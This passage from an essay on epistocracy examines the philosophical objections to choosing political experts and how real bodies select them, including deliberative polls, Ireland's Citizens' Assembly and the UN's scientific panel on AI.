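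Viehoff's argument seems to fit contested claims better than Estlund's does. A union member and a shop owner who both look carefully for a trustworthy labour economist may well choose different ones. The argument also explains why the choice of experts is less troubling for some subjects, since most people can tell that a virologist is the right person to ask about viruses. Viehoff denies that people must obey experts because of their expertise, but voters may still prefer competent candidates, and the designers of institutions may still take expertise into account.

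### Disagreement about who is competent

In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick distinguish two objections to allocating political power by competence. The disagreement objection is that reasonable people disagree about who is most competent to exercise that power. By contrast, they note, nobody objects to exams for airline pilots, because reasonable people can agree on who is qualified to fly a plane. The demographic objection is that even if reasonable people agreed on who is most competent, the most competent people might share a bias.

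Who counts as an expert on a factual question is less settled than who can fly a plane, but more settled than who should rule a country. People mostly agree on whom to ask about the cause of an infectious disease. On extinction from AI, they disagree about whether an expert needs knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the arguments about safety or a good forecasting record. Disagreement over who qualifies also needs a different remedy from bias that the experts share. Choosing a panel with equal numbers of men and women from every region helps with shared bias, but doesn't show that its members are the right kind of expert. Agreeing that only economists with PhDs count would settle who qualifies, but leave any bias that these economists share.

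Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-designed representative democracy can put especially competent people in charge without running into either objection. Holding office gives politicians the incentive and opportunity to get better at making policy, and repeated elections help voters select people suited to it. Nobody has to draw up a test of competence in advance. Regular turnover alone wouldn't be enough, since a system that gave everyone an IQ test every four years and let only the top tenth vote would still be objectionable. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that many existing democracies fall well short of what well-designed institutions could achieve.

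Their argument seems to support letting an elected legislature appoint the experts. Most citizens already accept the legislature's authority, and voters could remove the politicians who made the choice. But this would also invite the rigging that Brennan worries about, because a majority that expects to gain from one answer could appoint experts who would give it. If the answer key also determined who could vote, the voters best placed to object might be unable to vote in the next election.

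### The reply from modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a simulation can meet Estlund's requirement because everyone still takes part, so no group of citizens rules the others. Voters would have long interviews about their views, which could make them feel more involved than marking a ballot does. Research suggests that people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they feel listened to.

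The most important step is the claim that people's informed preferences are their real preferences. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines someone who supports cutting immigration because they think this will help the economy, and who later learns that immigration tends to help the economy. This person would regret their earlier choice and feel worse about it than about a stranger's identical mistake. Ahlstrom-Vij explains this by saying the person had acted against what they really wanted all along. On this view, a government that follows informed preferences gives people what they want rather than overruling them.

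This argument is persuasive when the person comes to agree that they were mistaken, but the simulation doesn't change anyone's mind. Someone who has read the research on immigration and still thinks it harms the economy has no reason to regret that view. Calling the simulated preference their real one assumes that the answer key is right. This problem hardly arises for basic political facts.

Ahlstrom-Vij also answers Estlund's worry about unknown biases. If critics can name the bias, the statistician should build a model that accounts for it. If they can only say there might be one, they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system could provide. Ordinary elections can misrepresent the public too, for example through low turnout or unfairly drawn districts. This is a good answer to an unspecified worry, but critics of the experts name the disputed answers and the people who chose them.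 Adding more demographic controls won't correct a wrong answer.

A wrong answer could also be hard to correct. Ahlstrom-Vij expects parties under modelled democracy to court the simulated public instead of the real one, so movements based on ignorance would receive less attention. If the answer key were wrong about minimum wages, campaigners who had the right answer would look ignorant, and parties would have less reason to listen to them.

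Modelled democracy probably comes much closer than a voting exam to meeting Estlund's requirement, as long as it tests only basic political facts. Each contested claim a designer adds to the test gives some reasonable citizens a specific reason to object.

### The comparison with actual democracy

Brennan concedes in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement, but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust. He thinks citizens have a right that anyone who holds political power over them be competent and use that power competently, and that universal suffrage violates that right.

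In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge doesn't justify power. A nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet, even if it would be good for them. But Brennan argues that incompetence is a reason not to give someone power over others. If so, he only has to show that some voters shouldn't have that power, without showing that experts deserve it.

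Brennan's reply is clever, but an epistocracy still needs a way to identify incompetent voters. Someone who loses the right to vote for giving the wrong answer about minimum wages can ask what entitled the examiner to decide which answer was wrong. For contested claims, Brennan's argument brings back the question it was meant to avoid. It works better for people who don't know which party is in government.

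Estlund also answers the comparison. In a passage quoted by Landa and Pevnick, he accepts that majorities rule over minorities in a democracy, but says that unequal voting rights add something worse by making some people formally and permanently subject to others. Someone who is outvoted once may win the next vote. Brennan could reply that a person can retake an exam, but that is little comfort to someone who thinks the official answer is false.

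Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, argues that the demographic objection doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy and relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. This may well be right about race and class, which a statistician can adjust for, but the argument doesn't address disagreement about who the experts are.

Brennan's comparison is most convincing when applied to experts instead of voters. Democracies already depend on central banks, regulators and advisory committees. Holst and Molander call this "the fact of expertise" and argue that the difficulty of identifying experts is a problem for any modern democracy, with or without epistocracy. A legislature debating the minimum wage will hear from economists whether or not there is an official answer key. Parties, lobbyists and journalists will choose many of them,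 often without explaining why. A published rule for choosing experts could improve on that, even if it isn't neutral.

### Refusing to name experts isn't neutral either

If a designer leaves experts out, the public's existing beliefs determine the outcome, which helps whichever side those beliefs favour. Caplan makes this point about tariffs in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He says that a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is mostly preventing that majority from bossing consumers around. He adds that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't.

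The same is true of simulations. If the test leaves out a mistaken belief about tariffs, that belief can remain in the estimate of informed opinion.

Estlund replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that he doesn't object to bosses as such. Some people can have legitimate authority over others, but "because I know best" doesn't explain why they have it. His reply is fair, and so is Caplan's point. Every option helps somebody, including leaving the experts out, so political effects aren't enough on their own to rule out choosing experts. Critics need to show that people on different sides would find a particular way of choosing them harder to accept than the alternatives.

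### How institutions choose experts

In Fishkin's deliberative polls, opponents are asked to agree on the briefing materials, which avoids having to rank experts. The organisers typically set up an advisory committee with members from different sides of the issue, who check that the materials present the competing arguments fairly. Participants then question panels of experts with differing views. This fits Estlund's requirement well, because people have to accept only that an opponent's case has been fairly put, not that the opponent is wiser. The method may also leave the central factual dispute unresolved, with each side's experts quoted in turn.

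One objection is that the organisers decide which sides to include. A committee of employers and union officials might agree on a briefing about the minimum wage that never mentions workers with severe disabilities, even though a minimum wage may affect them differently. Those workers would have had no chance to object to the briefing.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017, gave more of the choice to one person. The government appointed a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, to chair 99 randomly selected citizens. She arranged the programme of speakers with help from an advisory group of experts, and the citizens also heard from campaign groups on both sides. Anti-abortion campaigners complained that the programme favoured liberalisation, partly because it included speakers from organisations that supported access to abortion. The assembly recommended liberalising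 the law. Choosing the speakers didn't settle the dispute, because the constitutional ban went to a national referendum in 2018, and voters removed it by about two to one.

The British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. About 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. Independent experts under Bengio write the report and have the final say over its content. This protects the writers from governments, but people who doubt that AI is very dangerous could object to Bengio's influence, because he is prominent among those who are worried.

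The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses its members through a more political process. The General Assembly established the panel by resolution in August 2025. There were more than 2,600 candidates. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes that they serve in a personal capacity, so they don't formally represent their countries.

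The United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel, which was approved 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Her objection is close to Estlund's question about who made the experts boss. Choosing different experts would not answer it, because she objects to the body that chose them. The objection would be stronger if the panel could make rules, but its job is to summarise research, and governments can ignore it.

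Tony Oweke earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a greater role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly at large American ones. Excluding them would have removed one conflict of interest, but also some of the people who know the most about the newest systems.

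Oweke also objects that the founding resolution is vague because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel's work. The older UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity let all member states decide the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments also help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. This gives governments a reason to accept the conclusions, but the process is slow. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel has to report every year.

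IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes the list of members as balanced by geography and gender. That helps with the demographic objection, but it doesn't ensure a balance between people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who don't. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, as saying when the report was released in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A sceptic could agree and reply that science can't show that it will, either. Which statement should guide policy depends on whether one is more afraid of acting too late or of restricting a useful technology needlessly. The panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. That concern is reasonable,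 but it involves a judgement about which error is worse, and the panel's forty scientists have no special authority to make that judgement for everyone.

The dispute over the UN's role has continued. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). European countries had supported the panel's appointment in February, so the later vote shouldn't be read as a rejection of its members.

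A designer could also let the public choose the experts, which would answer the complaint that an elite picked them. But someone would still have to decide who can be a candidate, how to describe the candidates and whether voters choose individuals or whole professions. "Should economists or workers advise on the minimum wage?" would probably get a different response from "Should trained researchers or interest groups advise on it?" Opposing sides could agree on the wording, as they do for deliberative polls, though someone would first have to decide which sides to invite.
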